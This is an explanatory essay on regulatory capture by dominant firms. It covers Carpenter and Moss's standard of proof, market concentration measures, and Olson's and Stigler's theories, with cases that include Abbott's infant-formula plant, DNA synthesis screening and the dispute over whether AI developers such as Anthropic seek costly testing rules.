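# Regulatory capture by a few dominant firms that resist safety rules on grounds of cost

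## What regulatory capture means and how it can be recognised

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence produces policy that serves the industry against the public interest. Scholars have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, when a standard example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of American railways. Critics have since alleged the capture of financial supervisors before the 2007–2009 crisis, of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill and, more recently, of governments deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence.

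When a few firms hold most of an industry's sales or capacity, they often object that a proposed safety requirement would cost too much, and officials who depend on them for technical knowledge may come to defer to them. Some observers think that dominant firms use cost as an argument to keep rules weak. Others think that these firms welcome costly rules because smaller rivals cannot meet them. The objections may also often be correct, in which case an official who accepts them is doing the job properly. Choosing between these views requires a definition of capture that some cases fail to meet.

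### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation, in law or in application, being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. One favourable ruling would not qualify. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, adapted this and related definitions to AI. In their version, capture requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that produced it. It is therefore not capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good policy, or when officials adopt a bad policy without help from industry.

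Lobbying alone is therefore weak evidence of capture. Regulators of complicated technologies need information that only the firms have, and this need can lead them to favour industry even when they are trying to serve the public. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume, take this point from a chapter by Nolan McCarty, who adds that the public may still do better under such a regulator than under a ban or no regulation. The danger is information capture, which is influence gained by supplying or controlling the technical information officials rely on, including estimates of what a rule will cost.

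Agreement between regulator and industry is also weak evidence of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed the refusal to quiet pressure from existing stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record and found no sign of improper pressure. They also found that every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

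Another possible sign of capture is a weak rule or weak enforcement. After Deepwater Horizon, commentators described the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, as a rubber stamp for the oil company BP. According to Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, oil interests did pressure it, but so did voters and elected legislators, who had given it aims that were hard to reconcile. This does not clear the agency, but it means that an observer cannot tell from the disaster alone how much of the blame belongs to the industry.

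The fact that some firms gained from a rule does not by itself show capture. As Roger Noll pointed out, all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the American standard for cotton dust in factories after they had met it, and he inferred that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia, because American politics has many veto points, or because the public likes it.

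### Carpenter's standard of proof

Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) argues that several generations of researchers have shown that agency or legislative decisions correlate with what industry wants, but few have shown that the correlation amounts to capture. Officials may be representing a legitimate constituency or rationally weighing other features of the firms, or industry and the public may want the same thing. The introduction he wrote with Moss therefore lists three things that a claim of capture must establish.

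A claim of capture first needs a "defeasible" account of the public interest, one that argument or evidence could show to be mistaken. Carpenter and Moss do not insist on a particular account. It might rest on the repeated choices of democratic majorities or on a cost-benefit calculation from welfare economics. In an essay published on RegBlog and later in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more workable benchmark: the purposes of statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. He also warns that a rule whose costs exceed its benefits may be unwise without being a result of capture.

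The claimant must next show that policy moved away from that benchmark and towards the industry's interest. Finally, the claimant must show that the industry deliberately pursued this shift, and that its efforts were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Many people who allege capture omit this last step and offer a motive instead.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older such a commission became, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows that one well-placed adviser hoped to make use of the Commission. It is not evidence of what the Commission went on to do, though scholars have cited it ever since as proof that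 the railways captured their regulator.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, objects that their definition is exceptionally demanding because the public interest is hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss partly concede this. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until Congress abolished it, is the American case that comes closest to meeting the definition, but even there they call the proof of industry action and intent elusive. They accept that their standard may miss real cases but defend it by arguing that over-diagnosis is far more common. The standard is reasonable for scholars but suits legislators less well, because they have to design safeguards before the evidence is complete. A failure to prove capture under this standard should never be taken as evidence that it did not happen.

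Under this standard, whether a firm captured a regulator over a safety rule depends partly on whether the firm's cost objections were accurate. Suppose a dominant firm tells a regulator that a test is too expensive, and the regulator drops the test. Both the firm's effort and the regulator's shift are on record. But if the firm's figures were right, and the test would have cost more than it was worth, dropping it may have served the public, and the claim of capture fails at the first step.

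Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express in a little algebra. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the net loss that capture inflicts, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

and weak when the regulation stays above that line in spite of it. Take a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and set η at zero. Industry pressure that destroys 25 of value leaves a net gain of 15, so the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Pressure that destroys 50 leaves a net loss of 10. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most real capture is weak, and conclude that abolishing a regulator is seldom the right remedy.

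### Rules too weak and rules too strict

Capture can lead to weak rules or strict ones. Corrosive capture weakens, delays or removes rules the industry finds costly. Entry-barrier capture produces or keeps strict rules because they shut out competitors. The economist George Stigler had this second kind in mind when he argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Officials can corrode regulation without repealing it, by writing a rule loosely, applying it narrowly or leaving it unenforced. They can also use preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised, which Carpenter and Moss list among plausible examples of corrosion. They think corrosive capture has largely replaced the older kind over the past several decades, partly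 because firms can unite behind it more easily. Every firm in an industry gains from lower compliance costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. Their view is a judgement about plausible cases. Nobody has counted proven ones, and few would meet their own standard.

Writers on AI often use "capture" only in its older sense. Wei and colleagues observed that most commentators on AI governance use the word to mean that established companies support strict requirements, such as licences, to block newcomers. Dickinson (2026) reasons this way in *Law Proofing the Future* when he warns that technology-specific statutes will favour the large technology companies they are supposed to restrain. Two people can therefore both warn of capture by AI companies when one wants a stricter law and the other wants no law. A company may also support a registration scheme that burdens small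 rivals while opposing a test that would delay its own products.

Recognising capture also depends on whether the industry gets its way in an agency or in a legislature. An agency works under a statute, so an observer can compare what it did with what the legislature told it to do. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation by elected bodies less likely to count as capture, though they do not rule it out, because a legislature that votes a rule down has at least the express sanction of voters, which an agency lacks when it lets a rule decay. Stigler's classic examples, weight limits for lorries and the licensing of occupations, were mostly the work of state legislatures.

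The distinction matters for AI because few agencies yet regulate AI models as such, and most of the contest so far has been over bills. Carpenter's statutory benchmark is of little use for judging a bill, because the law whose purposes it would rely on does not yet exist. An observer has to use some other account of the public interest, and people disagree about what that should be. The 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. To call it capture when a company defeats a testing bill, a critic must therefore argue that the bill would have served the public interest.

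### How concentrated an industry is

Claims about dominant firms also need a measure of dominance. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of an industry's sales or capacity, and economists commonly measure it in two ways. The four-firm share adds up the percentages held by the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, squares the percentage share of every firm in the market and adds the squares:

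HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares of the shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an index of 3,000. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 with a single firm and approaches zero with a great many tiny ones. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. *Concentration and Market Shares*, a section of older American merger guidelines, notes that the index improves on the four-firm figure by reflecting how the top four divide their share among themselves and by including the firms outside the top four. The table compares the example with an equal division among four firms and with a seven-firm market that ProMarket (2024) used to explain the index.

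| Shares (per cent) | Four-firm share (per cent) | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 30, 15, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5 | 75 | 1,800 |

American competition authorities treat a market scoring between 1,000 and 1,800 on the index as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. Those thresholds come from the 2023 merger guidelines. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had kept the guidelines in place as of October 2025. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' market shares. If the two smaller firms in the first row merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10, or 400 points, to 3,400.

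Both measures depend on what the analyst counts. A company might hold a modest share of all computing sold over the internet but a very large share of the chips that can train the most advanced AI models. A high index also describes only the market, so the firms in the first row might face either a lax agency or a severe one.

### What compliance costs, and who does the testing

Compliance cost is what a firm spends or forgoes to meet a rule, including fees, staff, redesign and delay. A single total can hide which firms bear which parts. Suppose a safety law requires every AI developer to keep a testing team that costs $20 million a year, however many models it releases. That fixed cost is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. A per-unit cost, by contrast, roughly follows output. If each model needs a $500,000 test, a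 company that releases ten models pays $5 million and a company that releases one pays $500,000.

Delay is the hardest cost to verify because only the company has the sales forecast needed to estimate the loss. A two-month delay to a model that would have earned $50 million a month postpones $100 million of revenue. The true loss is smaller if customers buy later, and it could be larger if a competitor reaches them first.

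Whether a rule imposes fixed costs or delay affects a dominant firm's motives. A dominant firm that hoped to keep rivals out would want high fixed costs. Delay does the most harm to the firm with the most to sell soon, which is often the market leader, and so gives that firm a reason to resist. An observer who knows only that a rule "costs $100 million" cannot tell which kind of capture to look for.

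Mandatory testing, the safety requirement at issue for AI, is a legal duty to have a model evaluated for dangerous capabilities or failures. The law can require the developer to test its own model and report the results. The developer knows the system best and already has the staff and computers, so the added expense may be small, but unless the law prescribes the tests, officials see only what the company chooses to measure and report. The law can instead require testing by an outside evaluator, usually called a third-party audit. The evaluator needs access to the model, often before release, and someone has to pay its fee for each audit. A government body can also run the tests itself, which gives officials their own knowledge of the model, provided they can hire the specialists and obtain the computing power. If they are short of either, models wait in a queue and the cost of delay grows.

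A law may combine these forms, for instance by requiring developers to test every model and a public body to repeat the tests on the most capable ones. Testing by the developer differs from delegation, in which a regulator assigns its own inspection or certification work to the firm it regulates. Delegation lets the firm's employees make part of the regulator's decision, whereas a developer that tests under a reporting duty supplies evidence for someone else to decide on.

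## The view that dominant firms use cost arguments to keep safety rules weak

People who take this view expect corrosive capture to be most common where a few firms dominate the market. They start from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more readily than a large group whose members each have a little, even if the large group has more at stake in total.

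### Why four firms organise more easily than 400

Suppose a safety rule would cost four firms $100 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. The firms would lose $400 million and the public would gain $1 billion, for a net benefit of $600 million. If $20 million of lobbying and advertising were certain to defeat the rule, any one of the firms would gain by paying for all of it, because it would save $100 million. A member of the public who spends an evening writing to a legislator probably gives up time worth more than $10. That person would also get the $10 if other people did the writing, so everyone has a reason to leave it to the rest, which economists call free riding.

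If 400 firms share the same $400 million loss, each has $1 million at stake and none will pay $20 million alone. They could split the bill at $50,000 apiece and all gain by it, but each would gain still more if the other 399 paid. A formula makes the difference exact. Let L be the industry's total loss under the rule, n the number of equal-sized firms and S the sum that is certain to defeat the rule, with L and S in millions of dollars. Assume that spending any fraction of S buys the same fraction of certainty. A firm that spends one dollar then gets back, on average,

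L ÷ (n × S)

Each dollar a firm contributes returns 400 ÷ (4 × 20), or $5, in an industry of four firms, and 5 cents in an industry of 400. On these figures, a firm loses money by contributing once the industry has more than 20 firms. A member of the public with $10 at stake would get back $0.0000005 for each dollar spent defending the rule on the same terms.

Real contests are less lopsided. Olson allowed that large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders cannot have. An association of 400 firms, for example, might attract its members with technical advice and use their fees to lobby. People also join campaigns out of conviction, which the arithmetic leaves out. Concentrated industries still tend to win more often than scattered ones, a pattern that researchers have since tested statistically.

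### Power that does not depend on lobbying

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that business had influence even when it did not organise. Companies may respond to a policy they dislike by investing less, which leads to job losses and slower growth. Lindblom called this an "automatic punishing recoil". Officials who expect it may drop the policy before any company complains.

Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, call this structural power, which comes from a firm's place in the economy. They contrast it with instrumental power, which comes from donations, lobbyists, access to officials and the prospect of a job in the industry. They add that a firm can use structural power deliberately in bargaining if it has a good "outside option", which is what it would have if it refused the government's offer.

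Culpepper and Reinke draw their evidence from the 2008 bank rescues. The American and British governments both wanted healthy banks to take public capital along with weak ones, so that the state would not own shares only in the worst. The American government succeeded, and the country's nine largest banks accepted $125 billion, although the head of JP Morgan had told his board that the deal was bad for the bank. The British government failed because HSBC earned most of its revenue abroad and could refuse. Culpepper and Reinke argue that the American banks, despite having more lobbying money and better political connections, could not defy a regulator who controlled the market in which they expected to earn their future profits.

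This complicates Olson's argument, because how much firms spend on lobbying may be a poor guide to their power. Woll (2016) goes further, concluding from a comparison of bank rescues in several countries that the financial industry was most powerful where banks remained collectively inactive and left the government to carry the burden.

A safety regulator has less leverage over a firm that makes much of what the public needs. The regulator's most serious threat is to halt production. If the firm supplies 2 per cent of the market, its rivals can probably make up the shortfall, and the firm bears most of the loss. If it supplies 40 per cent, shops run out, and officials have to answer for the shortage as well as the hazard. The firm still loses revenue, so the threat has some force, but both sides know that carrying it out would also hurt the public.

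### Abbott's infant-formula plant

Abbott Laboratories held about 40 per cent of the American infant-formula market at the start of 2022, by its own account, and made about 40 per cent of its American supply at one plant in Sturgis, Michigan. The plant therefore produced roughly 16 per cent of the country's formula. It also made specialised products for babies with metabolic disorders, some of whom could eat nothing else.

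The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Abbott's plant in September 2019 and, after suspending routine visits during the pandemic, again in September 2021. The second time, inspectors recorded five faults, including insanitary conditions and inadequate handwashing. Both times, the agency classified the result as calling for voluntary action by the company. A whistleblower complained about the plant in February 2021 and again that October. Inspectors returned on 31 January 2022, 102 days after the October complaint. They found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young infants, on surfaces in the plant, and on 17 February Abbott recalled products and stopped production.

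The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the watchdog of the FDA's parent department, gives more ordinary reasons for the 102 days than the deference this view would predict. Someone covering a vacant post had archived the February complaint by mistake. Paper copies of the October complaint never reached the agency's leaders, probably because the mailroom was short of staff. The FDA had no deadline for starting urgent inspections, and it postponed this one when Abbott reported a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant. The auditors did not find that fear of a shortage had held anyone back. Lindblom's mechanism is difficult to test because it works through anticipation and might leave nothing in the files, but that is no reason to assume it was at work.

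Supply did affect the FDA's decisions after Abbott's infant formula plant closed. In a review of its response, the FDA (2022) said that it does not normally consider product availability when enforcing rules against unsafe food. In this case, it said, its leaders had to weigh possible contamination against the danger of babies going without formula, and they lacked the authority and resources to manage a shortage. On 16 May Abbott agreed to a consent decree, a court-approved settlement requiring specific corrections. The FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, defended the decree as the best way to reopen the plant as soon as possible under close supervision, according to PharmaLive's *Lawmakers grill U.S. FDA on response to Abbott baby formula safety*. The agency also temporarily relaxed enforcement to encourage other manufacturers to produce more, as Citeline's *US FDA Turns To Temporary Enforcement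 Discretion For Boosting Infant Formula Supply* reported.

Oversight of the Sturgis plant itself became stricter. The FDA inspected it six times between June and December 2022, up from generally once a year. So the FDA could dictate the terms on which the plant reopened, but it had strong reasons not to keep it shut for long. The FDA can also legally order a formula recall, but it had not used that power for several years and had no detailed procedure for doing so. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that it write one, and that recommendation was still open in July 2026.

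### Why cost works as a public argument

Cost arguments let a firm present its own interest as the public's. A company that opposes a rule because it would reduce profits will win little sympathy, but if it warns that parents will find empty shelves, it is describing a loss to the public. The two interests sometimes coincide, and at Sturgis such a warning would have been true.

Information capture does not require anyone to lie when the firm holds most of the evidence and an official who doubts its figure may have no right to see the records. Formula makers in 2022 had no duty to warn the FDA when they were running low. FDA Commissioner Robert Califf told a House panel that the industry had fought "tooth and nail" to keep the agency from gaining insight into its supply chains, according to News From The States' *FDA chief cites 'egregiously unsanitary' conditions at Michigan baby formula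 plant*. The law also did not require Abbott to report contamination in formula it had not yet distributed. The FDA learned of two such findings, from September 2019 and June 2020, only when its inspectors arrived in September 2021. The agency had 19 full-time staff dedicated to infant formula that year.

The benefit of a safety rule is harder to see than its cost. Suppose an industry has a one-in-fifty chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, and a rule costing $100 million a year would remove the risk. The expected benefit is $200 million a year, twice the cost. But in 49 years out of 50, on average, no accident would have happened even without the rule, and the firms can point to $100 million spent with no visible benefit.

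Even when people fall ill, the benefit of prevention may remain in dispute. The FDA received reports of four infants, two of whom died, who had *Cronobacter* infections after consuming formula from Sturgis. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that the agency never established a definitive link to the plant, either because the bacterial strains did not match or because it had no sample from the infant. The auditors also quote a former FDA official who thought the testing rule then in force had a virtually zero chance of finding contamination. The rule required testing 300 grams from a production run that could reach 60,000 pounds, or about one part in 90,000. A manufacturer could easily estimate the cost of more testing, but nobody could identify which infants it would protect.

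The cost AI companies stress is often lost innovation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) applies the corrosive view of capture, in which firms work to weaken rules, to the AI industry. It cites "regulation stifles innovation" and "red tape" as typical of how the industry portrays rules as unnecessary or excessive.

### Moving the duty from makers to users

An industry can also weaken regulation by persuading legislators to place safety duties on someone else. In AI, this could mean regulating the businesses that adapt a general-purpose model to a particular use, such as medical screening, but not the model's developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to analyze the effects of such a rule in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

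Their model has a regulator, a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies, with penalties strict enough that neither will break it. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The developer brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to a final level β₁. Either may walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version their profits are

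developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the developer's share of revenue, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of each company's safety work. Squaring makes each further improvement dearer than the last.

The table shows the results for an equal split of revenue, with r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1, as in Laufer and colleagues' examples.

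| Minimum safety level | Developer's level (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, both companies do some safety work because customers pay for it. When the law requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone, the developer can stop its own safety work. It saves its entire safety cost of 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue, because the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever it receives and still makes just enough to stay in business. Final safety falls slightly, while the developer's profit rises by almost a third.

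Safety can fall further. On the same figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop investing in safety, and final safety drops to the legal minimum. A minimum just above 0.375 therefore reduces safety by about a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot backfire, because the specialist must at least match the safety the two companies would have achieved without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the companies divide the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire as long as each company gets a share. In their simulation with three specialists, where companies invest in performance as well as safety, a rule on the specialists alone reduced safety for two of the three.

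This gives a developer a motive to favour weak rules on its customers. It is not evidence that any developer has acted on that motive, because the model includes no lobbying and treats the regulator's choice as fixed. The model also assumes that revenue rises with safety. If customers did not care about a hazard, perhaps because it threatened other people, neither company would do any safety work without a rule, so a weak rule on the specialist would have no voluntary safety work to displace.

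### Firms with different interests

The main weakness of the corrosive view is that it predicts a united industry. Olson's result depends on all four firms standing to lose the same amount. Suppose instead that one of them already runs the tests the rule would require. Complying would cost it only $10 million, and it would win $40 million of profit from rivals who had to raise their prices. That firm would gain $30 million from the rule, so it would pay for a $20 million campaign to support it. Legislators would then hear well-funded arguments both for and against the rule, and the public would have an ally without having to organise one.

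Companies at different points in a supply chain can also want different laws. In the table, a rule on the specialist alone is good for the developer but takes nearly all of the specialist's profit, so the specialist has a strong reason to demand that the developer carry some of the duty. Both do best under the strict rule in the last row, but they could not reach that result by agreement. Once the developer had done its share, the specialist would earn more by stopping early, and the developer knows this. A law that binds both would prevent the specialist from stopping early. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation, which a theory of firms resisting costly rules cannot explain by itself.

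## The view that dominant firms welcome costly rules their rivals cannot meet

Some companies openly ask governments to regulate their industry. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) offered the explanation that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, which then works mainly for their benefit. He acknowledged that some regulation burdens the industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought this unusual.

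### Why an industry might prefer rules to money

Stigler argued that an industry with enough political power to get favours from the state has a reason not to ask for cash. Newcomers would enter the industry to claim a share, and the subsidy would shrink for everyone already there. He used the American quotas on imported oil as an example. By his estimate, they cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, when the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He therefore expected any industry with enough influence to try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

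Stigler tested the theory by comparing American states' weight limits for lorries. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of lorries, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler found that weight limits were looser where farmers had more lorries, where the average rail journey was longer and where more of the highways had good surfaces. All three relationships were statistically significant. Railways with longer journeys had less reason to fight lorries, which took little long-distance freight.

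The third result also fits a public-interest explanation, since heavy lorries do more damage to poor roads. And the railways were using the state to regulate a competing industry, so the case is better evidence that firms seek rules for their rivals than that they seek rules for themselves.

Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected large occupations concentrated in cities to win licences earlier than small, scattered ones, because they had more votes and could organise more easily. Every statistically significant result was in the direction he expected, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he acknowledged that they were not robust. According to a critique in ProMarket, he also used only the most basic regressions and ran no checks on them.

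Another economist, Sam Peltzman, amended the theory in 1976. He argued that no interest group gets everything it wants because officials must balance its demands against those of others, including voters. A simplified version of his model shows why. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and buyers purchase 30 − p units when the price is p dollars. An official who sets the price wins one point of political support for each dollar of industry profit, and loses five points for each dollar by which the price exceeds $10. The official's support is then

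(p − 10)(30 − p) − 5(p − 10)

The industry would earn the most, $100, at a price of $20. Support for the official is highest at $17.50, where the industry earns $93.75. Near the industry's preferred price, a small cut barely reduces its earnings, but voters get the full benefit of the cut. The official therefore sets a price below the one the industry would choose, but still well above the one buyers would choose.

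According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later thought that capture theory fitted Stigler's own examples but did not easily explain the "social regulation" of health, safety and the environment that was spreading as Stigler wrote. Such rules do not usually fix prices or limit the number of firms, so their rewards for an industry are less obvious. Mandatory testing of AI models would be social regulation, so anyone who thinks AI companies want it as an entry barrier has to explain how a safety rule could keep competitors out.

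### How a safety rule can raise rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant firm might welcome a costly rule. In predatory pricing, a firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals. A large firm loses money faster than its smaller rivals and may never recover the loss. If it raises its rivals' costs instead, they produce less and the price rises at once, even if none of them leaves the market. The paper notes that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

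Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. Let σ be the dominant firm's market share. Let ε be the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent, and εₛ the percentage by which the small firms then increase their output. If a rule adds M dollars to the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by

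M ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than the price does. Suppose it has 60 per cent of the market, the elasticity of demand (ε) is 1 and the small firms' elasticity of supply (εₛ) is 5. A rule that adds $3 to the small firms' unit cost raises the price by $2, so the dominant firm gains even if the rule adds $1.90 to its own average cost. A firm with a larger share of the market has less to gain from burdening its rivals. With 90 per cent, the same rule would raise the price by only $1, because the small firms would supply too little to affect it much.

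A developer tests a model once and then sells it to many people, so a testing requirement may add nothing to the cost of serving one more customer. Salop and Scheffman's formula does not cover such fixed costs. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed that a firm can still profit from a fixed cost that falls equally on every firm, including itself, as long as it stays in business and a competitor leaves.

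Their result depends on a pattern in most standard models of competition among a few firms, where each firm that leaves raises the profits of the remaining firms by more than the previous one did. The table shows this for identical firms that compete on output, with illustrative figures in millions of dollars a year.

| Number of firms | Profit per firm before fixed costs | After fixed costs of 150 | After fixed costs of 225 |
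| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 144 | −6 | −81 |
| 3 | 225 | 75 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 175 |

With fixed costs of $150 million, the market has room for three firms, each earning $75 million. If a new rule adds $75 million to everyone's costs, three firms would earn nothing, so one leaves. The two that stay earn $175 million each, so they are better off despite paying for the rule. Customers lose, because fewer firms compete for their business. But if the firms are identical, a firm that lobbies for such a rule might be the one that has to leave.

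AI developers vary widely in size. Suppose a law required tests that cost every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $60 billion, and 40 per cent for one earning $50 million. The small developer might well close, but the large one would gain little. Even if it took over all $50 million of sales and kept half as profit, it would make $25 million, only $5 million more than it spent on its own tests.

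The market leader must therefore have a motive other than winning the small developer's present sales. The small developer might otherwise have grown into a serious competitor, or it might give away an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and so take much more business from the leader than its own revenue suggests. But a $20 million bill would not drive out another developer earning billions, the kind of competitor a market leader has most reason to fear today.

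### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few legislators would vote for a rule because it helped a large company harm its competitors. In his 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle explained how such a rule might pass anyway. Yandle had joined a federal body in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

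His name for the theory comes from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal liquor while the bars are shut. The two groups need not meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers provide some of the money.

The theory is easy to abuse, because almost any safety rule has sincere supporters and at least one company that benefits. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, a later essay, Yandle suggested looking at the details of a rule. Bootleggers want to stop legal sales of alcohol on Sundays but not Sunday drinking, so a law against Sunday drinking would attract only the Baptists. He considered the American clean-air law of 1977 the best example from that decade. It required every new coal-fired power station, even one that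 burned clean coal, to install costly scrubbers, which remove pollution from smoke. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States celebrated along with most environmental groups. Miners of cleaner western coal lost the advantage that a simple limit on pollution would have given them.

Yandle also treated stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones as a clue, since they spare existing firms a cost that every newcomer must pay. An observer can check for features like these without knowing anyone's intentions, which makes the theory more useful than a search for hidden motives. They are only clues, though, because officials sometimes go easier on old plants just to keep them open.

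### Screening orders for DNA

Established firms in commercial DNA synthesis have supported a costly safety rule for their own industry. Providers make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. Careful ones check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, commits its members to both checks. It has long claimed, based on its own estimate, that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. That figure combines many companies, so it does not show that any one of them dominates the market.

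Some of the software that compares DNA sequences with lists of dangerous ones is free. Checking customers takes more labour, because someone has to follow up unfamiliar buyers and suspicious orders. Providers publish little about what this costs. The work depends more on who is ordering than on the price of the DNA, so its cost is a larger share of the price of a cheap order. A $10 check, for example, would be 1 per cent of a $1,000 order and 10 per cent of a $100 order.

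A provider that skips the checks can therefore charge less and deliver sooner. Some leading providers have supported a legal mandate because it would take this advantage away from their competitors. Such a mandate would raise rivals' costs, and a critic could describe the providers as bootleggers. But the safety argument for a mandate is also strong. A dangerous buyer needs to find only one provider that does not check, so voluntary screening by firms with 80 per cent of capacity leaves a gap.

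The mandate would help the leading firms largely by making the others do what the leaders already do. Carpenter and Moss define capture as requiring that a policy also go against the public interest, so such gains are not enough. A mandate would look more suspicious if it required providers to join the consortium, or to buy one company's software when a free program worked as well. Neither requirement would be necessary to keep dangerous DNA away from dangerous buyers, and both would make it harder for a careful newcomer to compete.

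### The charge against Anthropic

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied Yandle's theory to AI. It casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, accepting that many are sincere, and established developers as the bootleggers. It argues that these developers have reason to want protection because competition is intense. By its account, five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Rules that are expensive to follow could ease that pressure by holding back smaller firms. R Street would rather leave AI governance mostly to private bodies such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters.

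This gives large developers a motive, but R Street does not show that any company supported any rule for this reason. The system R Street prefers could also favour large firms, because they can send more staff to a standard-setting body than a start-up can.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

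Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California bill the company had supported, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups were among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The second point is weaker than the first, because it applies to start-ups that build products on Claude but not to those that train their own models and compete with Anthropic.

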